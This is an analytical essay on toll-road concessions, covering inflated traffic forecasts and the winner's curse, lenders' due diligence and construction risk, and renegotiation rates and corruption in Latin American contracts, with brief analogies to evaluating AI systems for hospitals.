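Governments usually award a toll road to the bidder that asks for the lowest toll, the smallest subsidy or the shortest contract. A high traffic forecast makes all of these easier to offer. A company that needs $50 million a year must charge $2.50 per trip if it expects 20 million trips, but only $2 if it expects 25 million.

A road would carry the same traffic whichever bidder won, but nobody knows in advance how much. Suppose it will carry 20,000 vehicles a day, and each bidder's estimate is equally likely to be 16,000, 20,000 or 24,000. These estimates are right on average, but if the highest one wins, the winning estimate averages about 21,800 with two bidders and 23,200 with four. The four-bidder figure is 16 per cent too high, even though nobody has lied or made a systematic mistake. This is the winner's curse, which three petroleum engineers described in 1971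 to explain why oil companies had earned so little from offshore leases.

A bidder that understands the problem will lower its estimate before bidding, and lower it further when it has more rivals. But more rivals also give it a reason to bid more aggressively, and economic theory alone does not settle which effect is stronger.

Athias and Nunez (2008), in *The more the merrier?*, tested this on 49 toll-road concessions that 13 countries awarded between 1989 and 2003. They divided the traffic forecast in each winning bid by the actual traffic, averaged over up to seven years. This is the inverse of the Standard & Poor's ratio, so a number above 1 means that the forecast was too high. The ratios ranged from 0.8 to 3.4 and averaged 1.25, so winning forecasts were on average 25 per cent above actual traffic. The auctions had between one and nine bidders, with an average of 3.9.

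Auctions with more bidders produced less inflated forecasts. Athias and Nunez estimate an elasticity of −0.22, so a 1 per cent increase in the number of bidders goes with a fall of about 0.22 per cent in the ratio of forecast to actual traffic. Going from two bidders to four multiplies the ratio by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86, a fall of 14 per cent. They give the fall as 22 per cent, but applying the elasticity directly to the percentage change in bidders works only for small changes. Based on their coefficients, the winning forecast is about 35 per cent too high with two bidders, 16 per cent too high with four and roughly right with eight.

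More competition reduced the winner's forecast error in the real auctions, whereas it increased the error in the example with naive bidders. Bidders therefore seem to have more than allowed for the winner's curse. This is decent evidence that companies with money at stake take the possibility of error seriously. It is weaker evidence of how hard they checked, because a bidder can lower its forecast without counting any traffic.

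Athias and Nunez also looked at whether bidders were more cautious when traffic was harder to predict. In 24 of the 49 auctions, the public authority had published its own traffic forecast, which gave all the bidders some common information. In their simplest test, doubling the number of bidders lowered the ratio by about 16 per cent where the authority had published no forecast and by about 10 per cent where it had. Bidders on shorter roads also responded more strongly to competition. The researchers argue that forecasts for short roads are less certain because a long road draws on many separate journeys, so some of the errors cancel out.

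The number of bidders accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in the ratio, and it may not be the cause. A road with obviously strong demand could attract more companies and also be easier to forecast. Athias and Nunez acknowledge this problem but do not correct for it, because they doubt that the available statistical remedies would be more accurate. The main result held when they added controls for construction cost, contract length and whether the winner had worked with the same authority before.

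### Caution where renegotiation is likelier

A bidder has less reason to correct for the winner's curse if it expects to renegotiate the contract later. Athias and Nunez model this by applying a version of the soft budget constraint to an auction. A bidder that would accept an expected forecast error of *e* under a firm contract will accept up to *e*/(1 − *p*) if it expects to renegotiate with probability *p*. For example, a company that would accept a 10 per cent overestimate under a firm contract might accept 20 per cent if it saw an even chance of renegotiation.

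Athias and Nunez could not observe what each bidder expected, so they used stand-ins. The first was national income, because they reasoned that richer countries can spend more on enforcing contracts. For a road of average length in their sample, 107 kilometres, their estimates imply that doubling the number of bidders lowers the forecast ratio by about 16 per cent in high-income countries and 6 per cent elsewhere. The other main stand-in was the legal system. They assume that renegotiation is easier in civil-law countries, where courts reason mainly from general legal codes, than in common-law countries, where courts rely more on past cases. By the same calculation, doubling the number of bidders lowers the ratio by about 21 per cent under common law and 13 per cent under civil law. At one point in their conclusion, they describe renegotiation as likelier under common law, which contradicts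 their own results. A third measure, the authority's experience with concessions, had little effect.

One would expect both patterns if the prospect of renegotiation made bidders careless. But rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways that affect traffic forecasts, including the quality of their data and the stability of their economies. The statistical model makes this problem worse because it lets income change the effect of competition but omits any direct effect of income on accuracy. If forecasts were better in rich countries however many companies bid, the results could look like evidence that bidders there were more cautious. The legal comparison has the same weakness and even weaker statistical support. The sample was also too small to account for other differences between countries.

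When fewer firms bid, they worry less about the winner's curse and bid more aggressively, so a government that wants low tolls in the winning bid might restrict competition. But Athias and Nunez think an open auction is better in the long run, because it leads to more cautious forecasts, which make the winner less likely to ask for a new contract later.

### Deliberate inflation or selection

Some of the overestimation is probably deliberate. Nunez surveyed 178 forecasters, and only about a quarter said they were rarely or never under pressure over their results. About 46 per cent thought strategic manipulation played an important or very important part in final estimates, and another 42 per cent thought it somewhat important. Most said the pressure was for higher numbers. Athias and Nunez describe bidders choosing the toll they want to offer and then pressing the forecaster to approve the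 traffic it requires. Authorities can limit this by comparing bids. In one French auction, a bidder had to attend a special hearing to justify a forecast far above its rivals'.

Baeza and Vassallo think bidders in Spain inflated forecasts because the government was known to renegotiate contracts. They obtained forecasts for 14 of the 32 motorway concessions that the central government had awarded since 1967, and 13 of the 14 were too high. First-year traffic averaged about 60 per cent of what the winning companies had forecast. On the Tarragona–Valencia motorway it was about half, and the government later extended the contract from 26 years to 45, partly because of the low traffic. The shortfalls are larger than in the Standard & Poor's sample, as one would expect if renegotiation encouraged high forecasts. But all 14 concessions come from one country with a long history of renegotiation,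 so there is no comparison group without that history. They also predate a 2003 law meant to discourage renegotiation, so they cannot be used to test whether firmer contracts improved the forecasts.

Selection could produce much the same pattern without any manipulation. Suppose investors are considering many roads that would each carry 20,000 vehicles a day, and forecasts of 16,000, 20,000 and 24,000 are equally common. If they finance only the roads with the highest forecast, every road that opens will carry 17 per cent less traffic than predicted. The forecasts are right on average across all the proposals, but nobody can count the traffic on the roads investors turned down. Athias and Nunez call this the "survivor's curse". Unlike the winner's curse, it does not require an auction, only a decision about which roads to build.

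Selection could also help explain the difference between toll roads and free ones. NCHRP suggests that governments may build free roads whatever the forecast, but toll roads only if the forecast shows strong demand. It cites Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) for the argument that such selection alone can make the forecasts for completed projects look biased. Norway's accurate forecasts fit the incentive explanation, but they would also fit the selection explanation if Norway built most of the toll roads it considered.

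Selection makes it hard to measure scrutiny from forecast errors. Part of an investor's job is to turn down roads with low traffic forecasts, but this makes the forecasts for the remaining roads look less accurate. A high average error among completed roads is therefore compatible with a fair amount of checking. It is harder to reconcile with good checking, because a careful investor would know that the most attractive forecasts are also the most likely to be too high, and would discount them.

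Such an investor probably could not have removed all of the error. Andersson, Brundell-Freij and Eliasson (2017) took Swedish national traffic forecasts made between 1975 and 2009 and replaced the assumptions about fuel prices, fuel economy, incomes, population and car ownership with the actual values. Their main measure of error fell from 0.64 to 0.12. A reviewer who checked only the forecasting model would have missed most of that error. These forecasts covered a whole country, though, and traffic on a single toll road can also differ from its forecast because a competing route opens or an expected housing development is never built.

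An investor can know that toll-road forecasts are too high on average without foreseeing a recession. Flyvbjerg recommends comparing each new forecast with the results of similar past projects, a method called reference class forecasting. A crude version based on the Standard & Poor's figures would cut a typical toll-road forecast by about a fifth. This would have removed most of the average overestimate, whether it came from selection, the winner's curse or manipulation, but investors could not have used it to predict which roads would fail.

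Some investors may have made such a cut privately. All of these studies compare traffic with the forecasts that companies submitted or published, and a lender that distrusted a forecast did not have to correct the published number. Athias and Nunez note that lenders who suspect a forecast is inflated negotiate risk-sharing terms that protect them from losses. The forecast data do not show which lenders did this and which believed the forecasts.

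## Construction costs and loan terms: what lenders checked

A bank that doubts a traffic forecast or a construction budget can lend less, charge more or hold money back. Loan agreements are therefore better evidence of what lenders believed than the published forecasts are.

### From the first report to the last payment

Before lending to a toll road, banks usually appoint an independent technical adviser, an engineering firm that is not involved in building the road. The adviser reviews the design, ground surveys, timetable and budget. For many motorway concessions, international consultants also compare the construction cost with the cost of other projects, as Blanc-Brude, Goldsmith and Välilä note in *Ex Ante Construction Costs in the European Road Sector* (2006). A common benchmark at the time was €5 million per kilometre for an EU motorway built without private finance.

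Another firm audits the financial model, the spreadsheet that turns assumptions about traffic, costs and interest rates into the payments lenders can expect. The auditor checks that the formulas work and that the model matches the contracts and tax rules. It does not normally vouch for the assumptions, so a model can pass its audit even if its traffic forecast is far too high.

Lawyers review the contracts to see who pays if, for example, the ground turns out to be softer than expected. According to Engel and colleagues, lenders prefer a fixed-price building contract to one that passes extra costs back to the project company. They also check whether the builder has enough money to absorb an overrun without demanding new terms. They look for sponsors with experience, financial strength and an ability to lobby the government. The preference for lobbying ability has more to do with who will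 pay if the project goes wrong than with whether the project is sound.

The lenders then rerun the model with worse assumptions. The hypothetical road in the first section is forecast to have $40 million a year left after running costs and owes its lenders $30 million a year, so it can cover its debt payments 1.33 times. If tolls were 23 per cent below forecast, the average shortfall Standard & Poor's found, the debt would have to be only about 5 per cent smaller for the road to cover its payments. If tolls were 49 per cent below forecast, which is one standard deviation worse than the average, the debt would have to be about half as large. Lenders can therefore allow for average optimism by lending slightly less, but allowing for the bad cases may leave too little money to build the road.

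Lenders use these results to set the conditions of the loan. They may require the company to keep enough cash in reserve for several months of debt payments, and forbid dividends when the cover ratio drops below a set level. During construction, the technical adviser inspects the work, and the banks release the loan in stages as the builder completes it. Engel and colleagues add that banks tightly control changes to the project's contract. If the project still fails, the government has usually agreed, in a separate contract, to notify the lenders before cancelling the concession and to give them time to step in, replace the builder or find a new owner.

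The advisers work for the lenders, but the project company normally pays them from the money it raises. The advisers are usually liable to the lenders for negligent work, up to an agreed cap. An engineer whose liability is capped at $5 million would lose far less from a mistake than a bank that lent $300 million. If part of the fee depends on the loan going ahead, the engineer also has a reason not to find a fatal flaw.

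These checks are expensive. Blanc-Brude and colleagues cite an estimate that procurement costs for public-private partnerships, including those of losing bidders, exceed 12 per cent of construction costs, although this figure also covers negotiation and legal drafting. Banks hire much of their expertise one project at a time, and a hospital could hire an outside evaluator of AI systems in the same way.

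Lenders also often score a proposal by judgement before they build a detailed statistical model. *Risk Mitigation in PFI/PPP Project Finance* draws on interviews with 15 British project financiers and on loan documents, and identifies 36 criteria for judging construction, operating, supply and demand risks. But some of lenders' protection does not require them to examine the project. In *Mechanisms for protecting returns on private investments in public infrastructure projects*, Demirel, Leendertse and Volker (2022) interviewed financiers and their consultants and found nine ways of protecting returns. One was to spread money across many investments, which can let a bank with many small loans survive the failure of one it hardly examined.

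### Fewer overruns under private finance

If lenders' checks improved construction, privately financed projects should stay closer to their agreed prices and dates. Supporters' best-known figures come from the National Audit Office's *PFI* (2003), which surveyed the managers of 37 English PFI projects and compared the results with a 1999 study of ordinary government construction. The National Audit Office's *Performance of PFI Construction* (2009) repeated the comparison with 114 PFI projects and a new survey of projects without private finance.

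| Projects | Within agreed price | On time |
|---|---|---|
| PFI, 2003 report | 78% | 76% |
| Ordinary procurement, 1999 study | 27% | 30% |
| PFI, 2009 report | 65% | 69% |
| Ordinary procurement, 2009 report | 54% | 63% |

The gap between PFI and conventional projects in keeping to price shrank from 51 percentage points to 11. Much of the early gap may have come from comparing new PFI contracts with older public ones, since ordinary procurement was improving too. Blanc-Brude and colleagues cite other National Audit Office work from 2005 that found far fewer overruns in conventional projects after the government changed how it bought them, even though no lender's money was at risk.

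Even the 11-point gap is uncertain. The auditor warned against comparing its two 2009 samples, because they contained different kinds of buildings and it had received replies for only about 22 per cent of the conventional projects. Its ranges for the share of projects within price overlap, at 55 to 75 per cent for PFI and 42 to 66 per cent for conventional projects. The answers came from project managers, who may have been reluctant to report problems.

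The surveys are more convincing on who paid for overruns. In 2009, price increases on PFI projects came mostly from changes that public bodies or third parties had requested, such as a helipad for a hospital, and none came from the private side alone. Among late projects, 43 per cent of PFI projects and 67 per cent of the others also cost the public more than agreed. When the builder Jarvis ran into financial trouble, its projects in the survey finished up to three years late, but the public still paid the agreed price. Another builder, Laing, made heavy losses on a PFI contract for the National Physical Laboratory and sold its construction business in 2001.

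The evidence that lenders had chosen builders well is weaker. Of the 33 delayed PFI projects in the 2009 survey, the delay was attributed mainly to the private side's project management in 42 per cent and to Jarvis's finances in another 15 per cent. Due diligence should cover a builder's competence and financial strength, so more than half of the delays were attributed to problems that lenders were supposed to look for. However, the survey did not count the weak builders that lenders had already turned away.

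In its 2003 report, the auditor called funders' scrutiny before signing an important reason to expect projects to finish on time and at the agreed price, but it did not measure that scrutiny. Construction companies told the auditor that funders needed to know exactly what they were financing, so departments had to specify what they wanted, which led to fewer changes later. That would be a benefit of lenders' involvement, though a department could also write a clear specification without them. When the auditor later asked managers why their projects had kept to price, they most often credited the fixed-price contract and clear specifications. The auditor did not list lenders' checks among the reasons.

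Outside Britain, *Construction Risk in Infrastructure Project Finance* (Blanc-Brude and Makovšek) compared expected and actual construction costs in privately financed projects. *Risk Pricing Inefficiency in Public-Private Partnerships* (Makovšek and Moszoro, 2017) reports that the median overrun across 75 large projects worldwide was zero and the average was 2.3 per cent. Roads that governments bought in the ordinary way cost on average about 9 per cent more than their contract price. But the median of zero measures what the project company paid, and its builder had usually promised a fixed price and a fixed date. If the work cost the builder 20 per cent more than planned, the project company would still record no overrun.

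### The price of a fixed price

Builders charge for that promise. Blanc-Brude and colleagues, who published a later version of their study in 2009, examined 227 new road sections that the European Investment Bank helped finance between 1990 and 2005. Of these, 65 belonged to public-private partnerships. Before construction, the partnership roads were expected to cost about 34 per cent more per kilometre than the others, after allowing for differences in length, lanes, terrain, tunnels, bridges, local wages and country.

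The researchers then reduced this to 24 per cent to correct for low estimates of what ordinary roads cost. The bank had usually made these estimates six to twelve months before work began, and its staff judged that such estimates ran about 10 per cent below the final contract price. The correction is rough because the true gap could have been anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent. The researchers give a 95 per cent range of about 14 to 34 per cent for the final premium.

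They took the premium to be mainly the price of construction risk, because other studies had found overruns of a similar size, about 22 per cent, on European public roads. On that reading, governments paid roughly the same in the end and gained certainty. Makovšek and Moszoro argue that the two figures aren't comparable, because the larger overruns are measured from the decision to build, when plans are still vague, while the partnership premium is a difference between contract prices. Measured from the contract, the ordinary overrun is only about 9 per cent, which leaves roughly 14 to 19 per cent of the partnership price unexplained.

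Their comparison is the better one, because a builder that signs a fixed-price contract takes on only the overruns that happen after signing. But the figures come from different samples of roads, and besides risk, the premium may cover the expense of bidding and better construction by companies that will maintain the road for decades. Makovšek and Moszoro found little support for the idea that these companies build better roads. Auditors in Germany, for example, concluded that seven partnership motorways met the same standard as ordinary ones.

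A higher price can remove overruns without any better checking. Suppose a road is equally likely to cost $90 million, $100 million, $110 million, $120 million or $125 million, an average of $109 million. A government that budgets $100 million and pays the actual cost goes over budget in three cases out of five, and pays 9 per cent more than planned on average. If it instead budgets $124 million and pays a builder that fixed price, the average overrun falls to zero, and the builder loses money in only one case out of five, when it loses $1 million. The government pays $15 million more on average, although nobody has examined the ground or improved the design.

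Now suppose the lenders' engineer suggests a design that reduces the two most expensive outcomes to $110 million. This check lowers the average cost to $104 million, yet the government's overrun under the $124 million contract is zero with or without it. The builder's own costs would show the difference, but outsiders rarely see them. In the 2003 survey, only three public project managers knew how much their builder's costs had risen.

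Evidence from Oklahoma suggests that builders charge more when they are less certain about the work. Makovšek and Moszoro report that after the state's transport department began publishing its own cost estimates before auctions of ordinary road contracts, winning bids fell by an average of 11 per cent on complex work such as bridges but did not change on simple work such as laying asphalt. If lenders' due diligence had given builders equally useful information, it should have lowered their prices too. It may have done so, since the European premium might have been larger without the checks, but private contracts still cost more than public ones.

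British reviewers reached a similar view of the savings. Bankwatch's *Efficiency through meeting deadlines?* quotes a committee that found "no convincing evidence" that PFI projects cost less to build than conventional ones. The committee objected that judging projects by how well they keep to price after signing favours PFI. Global Construction Review reported that a later National Audit Office review also found little evidence of lower construction costs. However, in *Public-Private Partnerships*, Miranda Sarmento and Renneboog (2014) reviewed studies from many countries and found that most government reports judged partnerships good value, while most academic work did not.

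### What banks charged for

A loan's interest rate is usually a market rate plus a spread that compensates the bank for risk. If banks examined projects individually, spreads should be higher on riskier ones. *Risk Shifting through Nonfinancial Contracts* (Corielli, Gatti and Steffanoni, 2010) studied more than 1,000 loans, worth about $195 billion, that banks made between 1998 and 2003. It found that lenders relied on the project company's contracts with builders, operators and others to control risk. *The Role of Operating Contracts in Influencing Loan Spreads and Leverage* (Gatti, 2006) found that such contracts helped explain both spreads and the amount of debt, even after accounting for the country's credit rating and the industry.

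Corielli and colleagues also found lenders reluctant to lend more cheaply when a project's sponsor was also its builder or another of its contractors. A sponsor that builds the road can profit by overcharging the project company it partly owns. Gatti acknowledged that temptation in comments published by Bocconi University, but argued that having the sponsor build the road avoids cost surprises later. The banks' reluctance fits the second section's prediction that builders who own part of a road have weaker reasons to test its traffic forecast. However, the banks may have been worried only about the construction price.

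This is good evidence that banks read the contracts and adjusted their terms. It is much weaker evidence that they could recognise a bad traffic forecast or construction budget, because a spread reflects what the bank believed when it lent. Testing their accuracy would require checking whether loans with higher spreads defaulted more often.

Many banks also relied on another bank's checks. Large project loans usually have a lead bank that arranges the deal and invites others to join. Gatti, Kleimeier, Megginson and Steffanoni (2007) examined 4,122 project loans from 1991 to 2005 and found lower spreads on loans arranged by more prestigious banks. The researchers take this as a sign that a respected arranger certifies the project for the other lenders, but prestigious banks may instead have been able to choose the safest projects. If the researchers are right, one bank can do the expensive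 checking for all the lenders, and a similar arrangement might be useful when many hospitals buy the same AI system.

Banks charged more while a road was under construction, even though its builder had accepted the construction risk. Makovšek and Moszoro cite research showing that the return investors required fell sharply once construction ended, and that companies often replaced their loans with cheaper ones at that point. They suggest that lenders either did not know how small their exposure was or had too few loans to spread it. A simpler explanation is that a builder that fails cannot cover the risk it accepted, and the contractors Jarvis and Laing gave lenders good reason to charge something for that possibility.

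Defaults were fairly rare. A Moody's study of 954 partnership loans, which Makovšek and Moszoro also cite, found that 3.9 per cent defaulted within ten years, about the same as for companies rated Baa, the lowest investment grade. Careful selection could explain this, but so could fixed-price construction contracts and governments' promises of regular payments.

Lenders seem to have both assessed risk and passed it on, but the evidence mostly shows them assessing how well they had passed it on. For construction risk, this still required judgement, because they had to decide whether the builder could deliver the project and bear the cost of being wrong. Many lenders stopped lending against traffic risk. Makovšek and Moszoro report figures from the European PPP Expertise Centre showing that more than 90 per cent of the European partnership deals signed in 2013 left demand risk with the government.

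### Why construction risk is easier to transfer

A builder can reduce construction risk through its choice of methods and subcontractors, and by putting more people on a late job. The work typically lasts a few years, and everyone can see whether the road opened on the agreed date. Lenders can also stop funding the work partway through. If they release a $300 million loan in four equal stages and the work goes badly in the first, they can withhold the other $225 million until the builder fixes the problem.

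Nobody learns how much traffic a road will carry until almost all the money has gone into it. Finding out then takes decades, and the result depends on fuel prices, the economy and competing routes, over which the company has little or no control. Traffic risk is also harder to spread than construction risk. Engel and colleagues cite evidence that large builders can average out bad luck across many sites, whereas a recession reduces traffic on many roads at once.

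Makovšek and Moszoro conclude that making investors bear traffic risk mainly adds to the cost of finance. They also do not expect investors to screen out many bad roads. They found no sign that private forecasters predict demand better than public ones, and they think governments are unlikely to submit a politically favoured project to such a test. The first point damages the case for investor screening, although published forecasts leave out the roads that investors rejected. The second limits how many bad projects investors could refuse, but it does not make each refusal less useful.

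The risk that an AI safety claim is wrong resembles both construction risk and traffic risk. The developer controls how it trains and tests a system, much as a builder controls a site, so it could promise to pay if the system's error rate exceeded an agreed figure. But harm may appear only after years of use, a missed allergy may never be discovered, and the result depends partly on how the hospital's staff use the summaries. The hospital can limit its risk by starting on a single ward, having doctors check every summary there, and extending the system only if the error rate stays acceptable. A lender to a toll bridge has no such option, because it can't open part of the bridge to measure traffic.

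## Statistics on renegotiated concession contracts

Most of the evidence on renegotiation rates comes from Latin America, where governments signed hundreds of concessions in the 1990s. *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2002) covers 307 transport and water concessions in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. Governments and companies had renegotiated 162 of them, or 53 per cent, by 2000. The average renegotiation came 3.5 years after signing, according to *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2006), although more than 97 per cent of the contracts were meant to run for 20 to 30 years.

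### Why published rates range from 30 to 92 per cent

Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, used a larger set of Latin American and Caribbean contracts and found that only 30 per cent had been renegotiated. He counted only significant changes and left out scheduled toll reviews. *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts* (Guasch, Benitez and colleagues, 2014) updates the rate to 68 per cent.

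| Sample | Contracts | Period | Renegotiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guasch, all sectors | 942 | 1985–2000 | 30% |
| Guasch, without telecommunications | 669 | 1985–2000 | 41.5% |
| Guasch, transport | 276 | 1985–2000 | 55% |
| Guasch, water | 137 | 1985–2000 | 74% |
| Guasch, Laffont and Straub, transport and water in five countries | 307 | 1989–2000 | 53% |
| 2014 update, all sectors | not given | to about 2010 | 68% |
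| 2014 update, transport | not given | to about 2010 | 78% |
| 2014 update, water | not given | to about 2010 | 87% or 92% |

The 30 per cent figure is low mainly because the sample includes 273 telecommunications contracts, only three of which were renegotiated. Nearly all the telecommunications contracts were privatisations, and a government could often turn to a rival supplier if one company threatened to leave.

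The contract counts come from a table in Guasch's book, reprinted in Montecinos and Saavedra's *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts* (2014). For the five countries that Guasch, Laffont and Straub studied, the table lists 384 transport and water contracts, of which 241 (63 per cent) were renegotiated. Their own sample has 77 fewer contracts and 79 fewer renegotiated ones, which gives a rate of 53 per cent. That rate is probably too low, because they kept only contracts for which they knew whether and when a renegotiation had taken place, and this seems to have removed mostly renegotiated contracts.

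The same team's 2014 update, a set of slides titled *Contract Renegotiation of Transport PPP Projects* (Guasch, Benitez and colleagues), gives the water rate as 92 per cent in one table and 87 per cent in another. Some increase over the book's rate was likely, because older contracts have had more time to change. But a longer period of observation should also have raised the average time to renegotiation, which instead fell from 2.2 years in the book to 1.0 year in the update. Either the parties reopened newer contracts much faster or the later count includes smaller changes.

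High renegotiation rates also occur outside Latin America. The slides cite studies that found rates of 40 per cent for US highways, 50 per cent for French highways, 73 per cent for French car parks and 55 per cent for British projects in all sectors.

### What made renegotiation more likely

Guasch's book compares contracts with different terms.

| Contract or setting | Renegotiated | Alternative | Renegotiated |
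|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest toll or tariff won | 60% | Highest payment to government won | 11% |
| Price cap | 42% | Regulated rate of return | 13% |
| No regulator in place | 61% | Regulator in place | 17% |
| Required investments | 70% | Performance targets | 18% |
| Competitive bidding | 46% | Direct negotiation | 8% |

A price cap limits what the company may charge, so the company absorbs any rise in its costs. Under rate-of-return regulation, charges follow costs, so the company has less reason to seek renegotiation. Guasch thinks directly negotiated contracts have a low renegotiation rate because companies get such good terms at the start that they have little reason to ask for more. A contract may therefore go without renegotiation because it left the company with little risk.

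These comparisons mix sectors and countries. The two papers by Guasch, Laffont and Straub instead estimate how each factor changed the chance of renegotiation in a given year, holding the others constant. Having a regulator in place when the government awarded the contract reduced that chance. Price caps, recent recessions and government guarantees of minimum income increased it, although one might have expected the guarantees to spare companies the need to renegotiate. The 2006 paper also found fewer government-led renegotiations where bidders had competed on a payment to or from the government.

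More corrupt countries had more renegotiations led by companies but fewer led by governments. Guasch and colleagues suggest that corrupt officials may already share in a company's excess profits and so have little reason to reopen its contract. Elections mattered too, since 79 per cent of government-led renegotiations came after the first national election during the contract.

Governments do not assign contract terms at random, which makes these effects hard to estimate. If they used price caps mainly on safe projects, for example, a simple comparison would understate how much price caps encourage renegotiation. The 2002 paper tried to correct for this by replacing each contract's actual terms with terms predicted from its sector, the quality of the country's institutions and whether a regulator existed. The estimated effect of price caps grew, as expected if governments had used them mainly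 on safer projects. But this method needs a variable that affects renegotiation only through the contract's terms, and Guasch and colleagues admitted that such a variable was very difficult to find. Corruption, for instance, affects renegotiation directly as well as influencing the terms.

Their 2006 paper used a better method. To predict whether a Brazilian water contract signed in 1997 would have a price cap, it used the shares of water and transport contracts in other countries that had price caps at the time. International fashions and World Bank advice spread such terms from country to country, and their popularity abroad should not depend on how corrupt Brazil is or how skilfully a particular company lobbies. With this method, price caps still raised the chance of a government-led renegotiation, by 12 to 15 percentage points a year.

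That estimate is surprisingly large, given that the 2002 paper's data include 94 government-led renegotiations in 1,267 contract-years, an average chance of only about 7 per cent a year. Guasch and colleagues advise caution about the size of the effects. Some water companies also worked in several countries, which could link contract terms abroad to a company's habits at home. And 93 of the 94 government-led cases were in Brazil and Mexico, many of them in the same few years, so the sample contains far fewer independent events than cases. The direction of the price-cap result is more credible than its size, because the direction is the same in company-led and government-led cases.

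### Who asked for new terms and who gained

In Guasch's book, companies made 61 per cent of the requests for renegotiation, governments 26 per cent and the two together 13 per cent. The papers, which draw on the same World Bank data, report nearly the reverse, with governments starting 94 of the 162 renegotiations (58 per cent), companies 53 (33 per cent) and both together 15 (9 per cent). The difference is largest in water, where companies made 66 per cent of the requests according to the book but started only four renegotiations according to the 2002 paper. Guasch and colleagues concede that it is uncertain who should count as having started a renegotiation, because a government may call for talks only after the company has performed badly.

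Studies of Peru differ in the same way. Montecinos and Saavedra found that companies had requested 57 per cent of the amendments to transport contracts by 2010. *Opening the Black Box of Contract Renegotiations* (Bitran, Nieto-Parra and Robledo, 2013), which covers only roads, attributes 64 per cent of the Peruvian changes to the government, a figure that Guasch and colleagues reproduce.

The results of the talks are more informative than who requested them. Guasch's book reports how many renegotiated contracts included each kind of change.

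| Term | Changed in the company's favour | Changed against the company |
|---|---|---|
| Investment deadlines | 69% | 18% |
| Tolls or tariffs | 62% | 19% |
| Amount of required investment | 62% | not given |
| Assets counted when setting charges | 46% | 22% |
| Length of contract | 38% | not given |
| Annual fee to the government | 31% | 17% |

Companies gained more often than they lost on every contract term for which the table reports both gains and losses. In 59 per cent of cases they also won the right to pass more of their costs on to users automatically. The table doesn't give amounts, so a company could win a higher toll and still lose most of its investment. Preliminary figures in the same book suggest that private water companies in the region earned an average return of 13.0 per cent in the 1990s, below the 15.5 per cent or so that investors needed to compensate them for the risk.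 Investors apparently bore part of this shortfall even though water had the highest renegotiation rate of any sector.

### Useful adjustment and shifted losses

Nobody can foresee every event over a 30-year contract, and Guasch agrees that some renegotiation is desirable. Short contracts change as well. In a study of 819 ordinary highway contracts in California, the final price averaged 5.8 per cent above the original.

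Guasch is suspicious mainly because 85 per cent of the renegotiations in his sample happened within four years of the award. But the sample ended in 2000, so a contract signed in 1996 could count as renegotiated only if it changed within four years. This cutoff makes renegotiation look faster than it was. The early years are also when builders discover bad ground and governments fail to deliver land on time. In Chile, Colombia and Peru, between 51 and 62 per cent of changes to road concessions came during construction.

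A better test is who ends up bearing the loss that the contract assigned to investors. Suppose low traffic has cut a road's value to its investors by $100 million, and the government now wants to add an interchange that costs $40 million, including a fair profit.

- If the government pays $40 million, the investors are still $100 million down, and the contract has simply adapted to a new need.
- If it pays $90 million for the same interchange, taxpayers have absorbed half of the traffic loss.
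- If it also lengthens the contract by enough to give the investors another $50 million, they have escaped the loss completely.

Guasch and colleagues recommend in the 2014 update that a change have zero net present value, so that its future costs and benefits to the company cancel out in today's money, and that it leave each risk with the party that accepted it. *Extender o relicitar* (Bonifaz and Janampa, 2026) analyses similar tests that Peru now has, which require changes to be economically neutral, maintain the contract's economic and financial parameters, and preserve competition. Officials still have to choose the right starting point for the calculation. If they restore the profit that the company expected when it bid, they also compensate it for the traffic loss.

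By this standard, many renegotiations were not rescues. Bitran and colleagues' data cover 65 road concessions in Chile, Colombia and Peru from 1993 to 2010. In Chile, 69 per cent of the changes were for extra works, and the government had started 84 per cent of them. The average public cost per concession was $47 million, or about 19 per cent of the average initial contract value. In Colombia, it was $267 million, slightly more than the average initial contract value. The often-quoted Colombian figure of 283 per cent seems to be an average of each road's percentage, which gives small contracts as much weight as large ones. Part of the Colombian money paid for more road, since contracts there grew by an average of 55 kilometres and 6.3 years.

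Extra works can cost the public money without rescuing anyone. Bitran and colleagues found that government-led additions cost more in an administration's last year in office, when the government also left a larger share of the bill to its successors. This matches one of the signs of early spending that Engel and colleagues described. Future taxpayers were probably the main losers, and the investors may not have been facing a loss.

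### Low bids in Peru

Peru offers more direct evidence on whether companies bid low and then asked for better terms. Bonifaz and Saavedra (2023), in *Aggressive bidding and the renegotiation of concession contracts*, analysed 113 concessions and found that a 1 per cent increase in bid aggressiveness raised the probability of renegotiation by 2.4 to 3 per cent. The effect was larger in transport. They conclude that bidders planned to renegotiate once the government could no longer turn to a competitor.

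The winner's curse could produce the same pattern without any plan to renegotiate. Timing sometimes helps to tell the two explanations apart. Montecinos and Saavedra report that 18 of Peru's 21 transport concessions had been amended by 2010. In two of them, a northern highway and Lima's airport, the first request for a change came 13 days after signing, too soon for anyone to have learned much about traffic. But the most common reason for amending a contract, about a third of those given, was a change in the design of the infrastructure, which may be a sensible correction, a sign of poor preparation or a pretext.

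### Odebrecht's projects with and without bribes

In a 2016 plea agreement with US prosecutors, the Brazilian construction group Odebrecht admitted bribing officials in twelve countries. Campos, Engel and colleagues (2021) found in *The Ways of Corruption in Infrastructure* that costs rose by an average of 70.8 per cent in projects where Odebrecht paid bribes and 5.6 per cent in projects where it did not.

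Campos and colleagues compared the first cost estimate with the cost after renegotiation for 88 projects in eight countries, 62 of which had evidence of bribes in legal records or the press. The averages above give large projects more weight. If every project counts equally, the average increases are 59.1 per cent with bribes and 16.3 per cent without, so the ratio between them falls from about 13 to less than 4. Six Argentine projects account for 57 per cent of the total cost increase in the eight countries. In a separate sample of 105 projects in Brazil, costs also rose more with bribes, but the weighted increases were smaller, at 18.9 per cent with bribes and 4.1 per cent without.

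Bribes may not have caused the whole difference. Odebrecht could have paid them mainly on complicated projects whose costs were likely to rise anyway. Only 20 of the 88 projects were public-private partnerships, so the figures are better evidence about public construction in general than about concessions.

The individual cases are more persuasive. For a coastal road in Callao, Peru, the law required bids to stay within 10 per cent of an official reference cost. Odebrecht had paid the regional governor $4 million and asked him to raise the reference cost. According to an executive's plea agreement, the governor replied that the finance ministry would not allow it but promised to increase the project's value in a later renegotiation. The company therefore knew before construction began that the agreed price would increase.

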